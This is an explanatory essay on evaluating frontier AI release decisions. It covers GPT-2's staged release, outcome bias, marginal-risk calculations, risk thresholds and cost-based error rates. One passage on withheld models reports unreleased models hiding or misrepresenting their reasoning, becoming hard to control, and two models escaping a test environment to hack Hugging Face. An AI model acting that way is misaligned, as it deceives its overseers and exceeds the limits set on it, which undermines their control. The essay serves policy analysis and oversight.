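# Evaluating Frontier AI Deployment Decisions When Outcome Feedback Is Sparse

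## Release decisions and why outcomes seldom grade them

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay, withhold or withdraw an AI system, including for use inside the company that trained it. These decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because people fear grave harms from them, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These harms are rare, slow or hard to see, so what happens after a decision is usually weak evidence of whether it was a good one.

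Developers make most of these decisions, though governments sometimes intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls the United States imposed in June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about two weeks. Neither developers nor governments have a settled method for making these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that existing standards for managing AI risk largely predate general-purpose systems, and it lists deployment decisions among the unresolved problems.

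The main options, roughly from the most open to the most closed, are these:

- Open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone can download them. Nobody can undo this afterwards.
- Public access with safeguards. Anyone may use the model on the developer's servers, while trained refusals and filters stop it from giving harmful help. The developer can still watch how people use it and tighten the terms.
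- Staged release. The developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them to notice problems.
- Selected users only. Anthropic chose this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, it gave to partner organisations for defensive security work.
- Internal use only. The developer's own staff use the model and nobody outside does.
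- Withdrawal. The developer or a government ends access to a model already in use, which works only while no copies are loose.

Restricted release covers both access for selected users and public access with some abilities blocked. Developers cannot always keep to the release they choose. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

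### GPT-2 and the harm that never came

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early and unusually well-documented case. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though only about half its attempts were good, even on familiar topics.

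OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model, its training data and its training code, and would release a much smaller version and a technical paper. OpenAI feared that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media content, and automate spam and phishing. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the field time to discuss what to do about such models while fewer organisations were able to publish one.

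OpenAI's release decision for GPT-2 drew immediate criticism. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with some claiming that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was correct but thought OpenAI had handled the release badly.

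OpenAI then turned the refusal into a staged release by model size. It had published the 124-million-parameter version in February, and it added a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside partners studied the unreleased versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI counted the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

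*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the final account. OpenAI had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage, but most lacked the technical understanding to carry it out. It found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Seven years later, The Decoder wrote that the feared harms never materialised.

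That sentence fits at least three stories.

The fear may have been wrong. The model needed close human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably, so a spammer gained little from it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled actors posed a less immediate threat than OpenAI had first thought.

The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may have prevented harm by giving researchers time to build detectors and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. Two facts weaken this explanation without refuting it. By August 2019, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model did little to limit access to the capability. The full model has also been free to download since November 2019. If withholding it prevented the harm, the harm should have followed its release, unless people had adapted in the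 meantime.

The harm may instead have gone unseen. OpenAI's monitoring covered places where amateurs talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues say that state-backed groups are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

The evidence favours the first story for amateur spammers but hardly favours any story for states, because OpenAI would have seen much the same thing whether or not a government had quietly used GPT-2 for propaganda.

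### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can err by releasing a model it should have restricted, or by restricting one it should have released. The harm caused by a wrong release is the harm that restriction would have prevented. This may be less than the total harm people do with the model, since some of them would have done the same harm with other tools. The harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow is called its marginal risk.

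Wrongly restricting a model deprives users of its benefits. By the end of 2019, people were using the smaller GPT-2 models to correct grammar, complete code and write poetry. Some of the lost benefits may be protective. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar system called GROVER to generate fake news, found that GROVER was also good at detecting it, and argued that releasing large generators would help defend against fake news. OpenAI partly agreed but replied that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable.

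Both errors are defined by comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened under the option not taken. A developer can make either error even if its reasoning was faultless, because the world can turn out to differ from what the evidence suggested.

### Where the feedback goes missing

A reckless release decision can go unnoticed simply because the harm it risks is rare. Suppose a release has a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm in its first year. Nineteen times in twenty, no such harm occurs that year, and the developer looks as prudent as one who took no risk. Developers also get much less feedback than weather forecasters, who can check their predictions every day. A frontier developer makes a few major releases a year, each of a different model, and may never see the harm it most fears.

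Harm can also come late, after the developer has had to make the next decision. OpenAI left about three months between the stages of GPT-2's release, whereas serious research on a model's social effects can take years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in a later essay about GPT-2 that well-founded forecasts of AI harm do come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). The fears of 2019 fit that description. The use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, so OpenAI may have been right about the technology and wrong about that particular model. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting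 bind an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Some harm goes unnoticed or cannot be traced to the model. Once GPT-2's weights were public, OpenAI had no record of who was running it. It could only look for text the model had produced, and it built a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. If one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, a detector that errs 5% of the time on either kind of post will, out of 10,000 posts, correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI judged that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or better, and accuracy fell when someone trained the model further on new material. Even a perfect detector would establish only that a machine wrote the text, not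 whether the text deceived anyone or whether a hired writer would have done the same job. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remain limited in 2026.

More cases, more time and better monitoring can ease all of these difficulties, but they cannot show what would have happened under the option not taken. OpenAI waited until November 2019 to release the full GPT-2, so nobody can compare what followed with the results of a full release in February.

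### What nobody learns about a detained defendant

Statisticians know this last difficulty from the study of bail. A judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, and a researcher wants to know how well the judge, or a program that might advise the judge, predicts who will fail to appear in court. The researcher can look up the outcome for released defendants, but there is no outcome to look up for those who were detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a program should predict, and the labels are selective because the judge's decision determines which cases receive one. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system.

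The court record can mislead. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that a jailed defendant in practice always appears in court, so the file of someone who would have fled looks the same as the file of someone who would not. Similarly, a withheld AI model has no public record of harm, whether or not it would have caused harm if released.

In the data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear. They set bail for the other 31%. Of that group, 45% eventually got out and 9% failed to appear. In total, 13% of all defendants are known to have failed to appear, and about 17% never left jail before trial. If everyone in jail had been released as well, the total failure rate could have been anywhere from 13%, if they had all appeared, to 30%, if none had. Critics who think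 the judges were too harsh and critics who think they were too lenient can therefore both cite these data.

Evaluators cannot fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal history. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that judges also react to things no dataset contains, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom. If those things predict flight, detained defendants are riskier than released ones with the same recorded characteristics. The same problem arises when someone argues that a withheld model would have been safe because earlier releases were. The developer may have withheld it because of something it saw in testing that the earlier models did not show.

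Researchers can partly work around the missing outcomes in bail decisions because judges differ in leniency and some courts assign cases to judges at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released. The program under test then detains those it predicts are riskiest, until the share still released matches a stricter judge's. The researcher compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with the stricter judge's figure. Since the outcomes of all these defendants are known, nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, researchers can only try out different assumptions.

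Nothing like this exists for frontier models, because there are few developers, no two models are alike, and models are not randomly assigned to cautious or bold companies. The closest equivalent to a lenient judge is a competitor that releases a similar model. In 2019, students at Brown University published a model like GPT-2, partly to show that it was feasible. The lack of apparent harm afterward was only weak evidence about what OpenAI's own release would have done, since fewer people had probably heard of the students' model, and a copy may be weaker than the original in the capability that caused concern.

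Outcome feedback is also scarcer for wrong restrictions than for wrong releases. Victims of a wrong release may come forward, but after a wrong restriction nobody can point to the program that was never written or the security flaw that was never found. A critic who relies on visible damage will therefore find evidence against releases and almost none against restrictions.

### Judging the bet by how it came out

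People grade decisions by results anyway. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, start from a distinction that decision analysts regard as elementary: a decision under uncertainty is a bet, and its quality depends on the stakes and the odds as they stood when someone made it. Good and bad decisions can each end well or badly. For the release of a model the four combinations look like this:

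| | No serious harm follows | Serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | The developer tests the model thoroughly, finds little danger and releases it. Nothing goes wrong. | The developer does the same, and an attacker finds a use that no reasonable test would have exposed. |
| Bad decision | The developer skips the tests and releases the model. Nobody happens to exploit it. | The developer skips the tests, and an attacker exploits a weakness that they would have exposed. |

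When serious harm is rare, nearly every release lands in the left-hand column, where careful and careless developers look alike.

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge a decision separately from its outcome. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases and rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician operates on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. When the man survived, the students gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85. When he died, they gave the same decision, with the same odds, −0.05. Over all matched pairs of cases, the decision scored 0.70 higher when it succeeded. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to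 count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when they succeeded.

Students may have suspected the physician of knowing more than the text told them, so the third experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the safe $200 at 15.1 when the wheel showed that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when it would have won. A company that withholds a model has likewise declined a gamble, and if similar models later circulate without disaster, its caution will look worse than it did at the time.

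In the fifth experiment, the bias favored the worse decision. Each of 111 students imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In two of the four versions, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense only after a black card, which suggests a bad deck. Yet when the other student switched after a black card and lost again, 12 students became less willing to let that person choose for them and 3 became more willing. When the other student switched after a red card and won again, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

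These were small samples of students, but the central result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. The effect was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

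Outcomes still provide some evidence. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that an outcome can be informative about the odds in a series of similar decisions. It can also hint at what the decision maker knew, which matters most when the decision maker has reason to mislead. AI developers often have such a reason, and they hold test results that outsiders never see. A disaster after a release is therefore a fair reason to investigate what the company knew, though a year without incident is a much weaker reason to drop an investigation.

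Some criticism of a release decision does not depend on its outcome. In 2019 Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 had been very useful, because the work was easy to replicate. OpenAI had conceded that the work was easy to replicate when it announced the model in February 2019, so the objection was as strong then as it is now, regardless of how people used the model.

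## Comparing release with restriction before deciding

Since results seldom show whether a release decision was good, anyone who judges it later needs to know what the developer expected at the time. The developer can make that possible by comparing its options in numbers before it chooses. For a restriction, the core of the comparison is one multiplication:

*harm averted = (yearly risk with release − yearly risk without release) × years until others offer the same capability × size of the loss*

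Against this the developer sets the benefits that users forgo while the restriction lasts.

The yearly risk with release is the probability that a specified harm, such as a cyberattack that blacks out a large city, occurs within a year if the developer releases the model on the terms it is considering. The yearly risk without release is the probability of the same harm if the developer restricts the model. This second risk is seldom zero, because attackers already have other tools and may steal the model.

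Developers can't look these probabilities up in a record of past disasters, so they have to build them up from parts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from a risk model, which maps the pathways from a system's capabilities to harm. For a biological attack, a company could ask separate assessors how much the system helps with planning the attack and with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Splitting the question makes it harder for any one assessor to sway the overall estimate, but each answer is still a forecast and can be as wrong as other forecasts of rare events.

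The period until others offer the same capability ends when people shut out by the restriction can get equivalent help elsewhere. It does not end if a rival trains an equally capable model but also restricts it. Estimates of the period's length can be imprecise. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic expected similar models from other companies in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

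The size of the loss is the damage the harm would do if it occurred, measured in the same unit as the benefits. A developer that fears several harms repeats the multiplication for each one and adds the results.

As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss is 0.5% with release and 0.3% without, and rivals are six months behind. Release adds 0.2 percentage points of risk a year, so restriction averts 0.1 points over the six months, which is worth $1 billion. If rivals are only one month behind, restriction averts about 0.017 points, worth about $170 million.

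These are expected values. In any single case the harm either happens or does not, and a society that could not recover from it has reason to give up more than the harm's expected value to avoid it.

The next table starts from the six-month example and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Harm averted if the true value is half | Harm averted if the true value is double |
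|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with release | 0.5% | −$250 million | $3.5 billion |
| Yearly risk without release | 0.3% | $1.75 billion | −$500 million |
| Time until others match it | 6 months | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Size of the loss | $1 trillion | $500 million | $2 billion |

The estimate of harm averted is most sensitive to the yearly risk with release, then to the risk without release, because only the difference between them matters. Overestimating the risk with release by 10%, at 0.55%, inflates the harm averted by 25%. The same error in the loss or the waiting time inflates it by 10%. The negative figures mean that restriction makes the harm more likely, which can happen if defenders needed the model more than attackers did. Many factors, such as the number of capable attackers, raise or lower both risks together, so it is usually safer to estimate directly how much risk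 a release adds than to subtract one small estimate from another.

Restricting the model deprives users of its benefits only until rivals offer the same thing. If those benefits arrive at a steady rate, a shorter wait reduces, by the same proportion, the benefits users lose and the expected losses that restriction avoids, so it doesn't change which option is better. In the example, release adds $2 billion a year in expected losses. If users would gain more than $2 billion a year from the model, release is the better choice whether rivals are one month behind or six.

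The waiting time can change the decision when restriction has a fixed cost. If vetting users and running a separate service costs $500 million, a restriction that averts $170 million in harm cannot pay for itself, while one that averts $1 billion might. The wait also matters more when defenders use it to make lasting repairs. If they fix security flaws before attackers get an equivalent model, some of the benefit continues after rivals catch up, so the multiplication underestimates the total benefit.

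### Marginal risk and its baselines

The gap between the two yearly risks is the marginal risk of release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it for open-weight models. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily new defences could counter any increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. That did not make the six wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had added risk.

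The steps led to different answers for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because amateurs could now produce images of a specific person, the models ran on ordinary phones, and plausible defences were hard to find.

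The finding about software flaws depended on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a developer should not apply an older model's estimate to a stronger model.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of holding it back. The steps also cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

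Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a baseline, and developers choose different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides them into pre-AI baselines, such as the technology of 2023, and post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their published policies about which kind they mean. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. For example, OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company had released a model with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker protection, as long as this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

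The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can switch to another that is just as capable. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can rarely verify how capable a competitor's model is or how good its safeguards are. Some risks also grow with the number of users, regardless of what rivals do. If one chatbot gives harmful health advice, a second that gives the same advice to another hundred million people adds harm. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

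Another objection is that small increases in risk can accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which they add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted at once. Suppose every developer accepts any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk. Ten such releases can raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.3%, even though each one passes the test. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That share may still be intolerable if the total is.

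Basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the frontier has the same problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models, and only light measures for open models well below that level. As the best closed models improve, open models that would once have received the most intensive testing qualify for light measures.

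A fixed baseline would expose the accumulation. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed standards are consistent but could handicap a developer if others proceed regardless.

Developers can use both baselines, because they serve different purposes. To find out what restricting its own model would achieve, a company has to compare release with the world as it is, including its competitors. Whether society is running too much risk from AI depends on the total risk, which a company leaves out if it reports only its marginal risk. Measuring how the total grows requires a fixed baseline.

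The two questions differ most when companies expect one another to release. In another invented case, two companies have the dangerous capability. The first could release now and the second a month from now, and nobody else is within six months of them. If only the first company holds back, it averts a month of added risk, worth about $170 million on the earlier figures. If both hold back, they avert six months of added risk, worth $1 billion. Each can correctly report that its own restriction would achieve little, and both release. Koessler and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. So a developer that relies on a short waiting time should record which competitors it has in mind and whether it asked them to wait.

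### Should a threshold decide?

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds, which are limits set in advance on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

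AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Tests can measure ability far more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues note that when setting these thresholds, companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to disaster, and much less how likely that was.

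The best argument for risk thresholds is that a company can set them before it estimates a model's risk. Once the estimate is in, a company that has spent heavily on the model has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, but it cannot move a limit it has already committed to without someone noticing. Thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and tying a threshold to an action makes it harder for the company to ignore an alarming estimate.

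The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough. A threshold of one in 10,000 is of little use if competent analysts estimate the same model's risk at one in 100 and one in a million. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easier. Other industries also don't agree on a limit that AI companies could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

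They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use them to choose its capability thresholds. Alternatively, breaching a risk threshold could trigger a step short of a ban, such as further tests or notifying the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 was close to this. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. By early September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold but would soon be released broadly, with its strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The threshold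 delayed the release and changed its terms but did not block it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, with fair reason, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Even so, a company that revises its limits when a model is close to or past them gives up much of the protection that setting them in advance was meant to provide. An outside judge would want to see both versions and the reasons for each change.

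Thresholds also cannot replace the comparison. With a limit on total risk of 0.1% a year, both options in the invented example would breach it, at 0.5% and 0.3%. The situation would be intolerable by that standard, and someone should reduce the risk by other means, but the developer would still have to choose between the two options.

### Letting the costs set the error rate

A developer has to decide how sure it should be that a model is dangerous before restricting it. Statisticians have studied a similar question for drugs. A regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, or by rejecting one that does work, which leaves them ill. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that has no effect. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, write that medicine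 took its conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a product has quite different consequences.

They replaced the convention with a calculation. They used American health statistics to rate harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Medical side effects averaged 0.07 per patient. Pancreatic cancer, which has few good treatments, scored 0.71, and prostate cancer scored 0.05. They assumed even odds that a new drug works, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, counting both the patients who receive a useless drug during the trial and those who wait for a good one while the trial runs.

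In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal probability of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% threshold is thus about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

Once the trial is over, the calculation reduces to a simple rule. The regulator should approve the drug if the probability that it works is greater than

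*cost of a wrong approval ÷ (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection)*

This is 0.07 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07 ÷ 0.12, or about 58%, for prostate cancer. A dying patient should therefore accept a treatment whose chance of working is too low to justify it for someone with a milder disease.

For an AI model, the developer should restrict if the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than

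*cost of a wrong restriction ÷ (cost of a wrong restriction + cost of a wrong release)*

If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would be 49 times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict a model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 2%. The developer will then restrict many harmless models, which doesn't mean the policy is bad. If the two errors would be equally bad, the developer should restrict only if the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

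Outsiders can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from a company's decision how it weighs the two errors. A company that releases a model while believing there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous has acted as though a wrong restriction is at least a ninth as bad as a wrong release. The company may not have intended that weighting, but critics can ask it to defend one.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Isakov and colleagues could draw on trials with thousands of patients and on national statistics for the burden of each disease, but AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes. Side effects fall mostly on patients who might benefit from the drug, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Medicine has also been slow to base error rates on the harm each kind of error causes. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on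 the US Food and Drug Administration's recent guidance, notes that the first approach to trial design proposed in the guidance still calibrates the trial to a fixed rate of wrong approvals. The principle that an acceptable error rate depends on the harm from both kinds of error still applies to AI. A developer that demands near-certainty of safety, or near-certainty of danger, should be able to name the harms that justify that standard.

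### The risks of withholding

Developers often keep using a restricted model internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. The yearly risk without release therefore has to include whatever can go wrong inside the company.

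*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. A company that withholds its best model can still use it to design the next one. If the withheld model has harmful aims, or serves only a few people at the top, it may pass those aims or loyalties on to its successor before anyone outside has examined either model. By the time the company considers releasing a system powerful enough to seize control, the essay argues, the decision comes too late. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models and underestimates the technology, and outside safety researchers can't study the best systems.

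The essay presents this view tentatively and gives reasons to doubt it. Public access makes misuse easier in the short run, especially for biological weapons, where defence may be harder than attack. It also gives competitors a strong research tool and lets them train their own models on the released model's output, which speeds up the whole field. The essay describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release.

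The argument is strongest for a company whose models do much of its research, and weak for one that restricts a model and leaves it idle. It also depends on what outsiders would do with access. A public release helps expose harmful aims only if users can notice them, and a model that can deceive its developer may deceive users too. Giving a few outside testers access would provide some of this scrutiny, though the author thinks it would lose most of the benefits of a public release.

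Reports from November 2026 strengthened the concern about internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. In July 2026, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

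The sources in Mills are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how representative they are or what the tests involved. But an Anthropic spokesperson agreed with their central point on the record, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and mentioned that the company had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither statement shows how large the internal risk is. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to offer outsiders the abilities of advanced models only through products for business, science and mathematics. It also reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use would remain risky.

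In the invented example, suppose withholding the model leads the company to rely on it more in its own research, which raises the yearly risk without release from 0.3% to 0.4%. The harm averted over six months then falls by half, to $500 million. If the risk rises to 0.5%, withholding the model averts no harm. A company that wants credit for restricting a model should therefore say what it will do with the model in the meantime.

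The usual reply is that a company can release a withheld model later but cannot always take back a released one, and can never take back open weights. The comparison can include the value of being able to wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance that three more months of testing will reveal a flaw that would cause $20 billion in expected harm if the weights were already public. Waiting is then worth $1 billion, before subtracting what users lose in those months. The same wait is worth much less for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could cut off access after finding the flaw and prevent further harm. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for caution about open weights, but a weaker one for caution about hosted access.

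Withholding a model can also have permanent effects. If a company uses a flawed, unreleased model to build its successor, releasing that model later will not repair the successor. Competitors that trained on a hosted model's output keep what they learned even after the developer withdraws the model. The comparison should list the irreversible effects of each option.

### The record to keep

A developer that has made these comparisons should write them down before it acts and keep the record unchanged. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a dated record makes that harder to do unnoticed. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute highly critical of the large developers, challenges companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief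 where others can criticise it. MIRI expects the numbers to look poorly justified. A company that disagrees also has reason to publish its numbers, except for details that would help an attacker.

For the invented example, with $600 million in forgone benefits, a record might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Options | Public access with safeguards; selected users only; internal use only; no use at all. |
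| Choice | Selected users only, for up to six months. |
| Harm considered | A cyberattack causing about $1 trillion in damage. |
| Probabilities | 0.5% a year with public access (range 0.2% to 2%); 0.3% with selected users only (range 0.1% to 1%), including 0.1% from use inside the company. |
| Waiting time | Six months (range one to 18), with the names of the competitors the estimate relies on. |
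| Expected result | $1 billion in harm averted, against $600 million in benefits forgone. |
| Total risk | Yearly risk compared with 2023, as well as with current models. |
| Reasons | The tests, forecasts and assumptions behind each number, and the objections of anyone who disagreed. |
| What would change the choice | A competitor offers the same capability publicly; new tests put the added risk below 0.12 percentage points a year; benefits forgone exceed $1 billion. |
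| Next review | In six weeks, or as soon as one of these conditions occurs. |

Release and restriction break even at an added yearly risk of 0.12 percentage points. Over six months, that much added risk of a $1 trillion loss comes to an expected $600 million, the same as the benefits forgone. Below 0.12, restriction costs more than it saves. A test that can distinguish 0.2 from 0.1 is therefore worth paying for, but one that can only distinguish 0.2 from 0.3 would not change the decision, because both are above the break-even point.

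The ranges matter as much as the central figures. If the added risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 points to 1 point, restriction averts between $100 million and $5 billion in expected harm, and a developer that records only $1 billion hides how close the decision was. The developer should also record why it rejected each alternative, since a critic may accept every probability and still prefer a different option, such as also restricting use inside the company.

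Review dates are useful even when nobody can settle which option is best. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of a report on open weights by the US government agency NTIA, could not conclude whether open weights add more risk than benefit. It lists several approaches to such uncertainty, including plans that specify possible actions and when to reconsider them. But a developer can act on a later review only if it has not yet published the weights, so it has to settle the conditions for release beforehand.

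## How much a record without harm proves

Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from null results, which are tests or periods of use in which nobody observed harm. For example, a company might send a model hundreds of dangerous requests and get no dangerous answer, or the model might spend a year in public use without a known disaster. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how rare the feared harm is, and the same few formulas apply to both tests and periods of use.

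### The rule of three

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a fraction p of dangerous requests, and each response is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful response in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester rejects any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

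*95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

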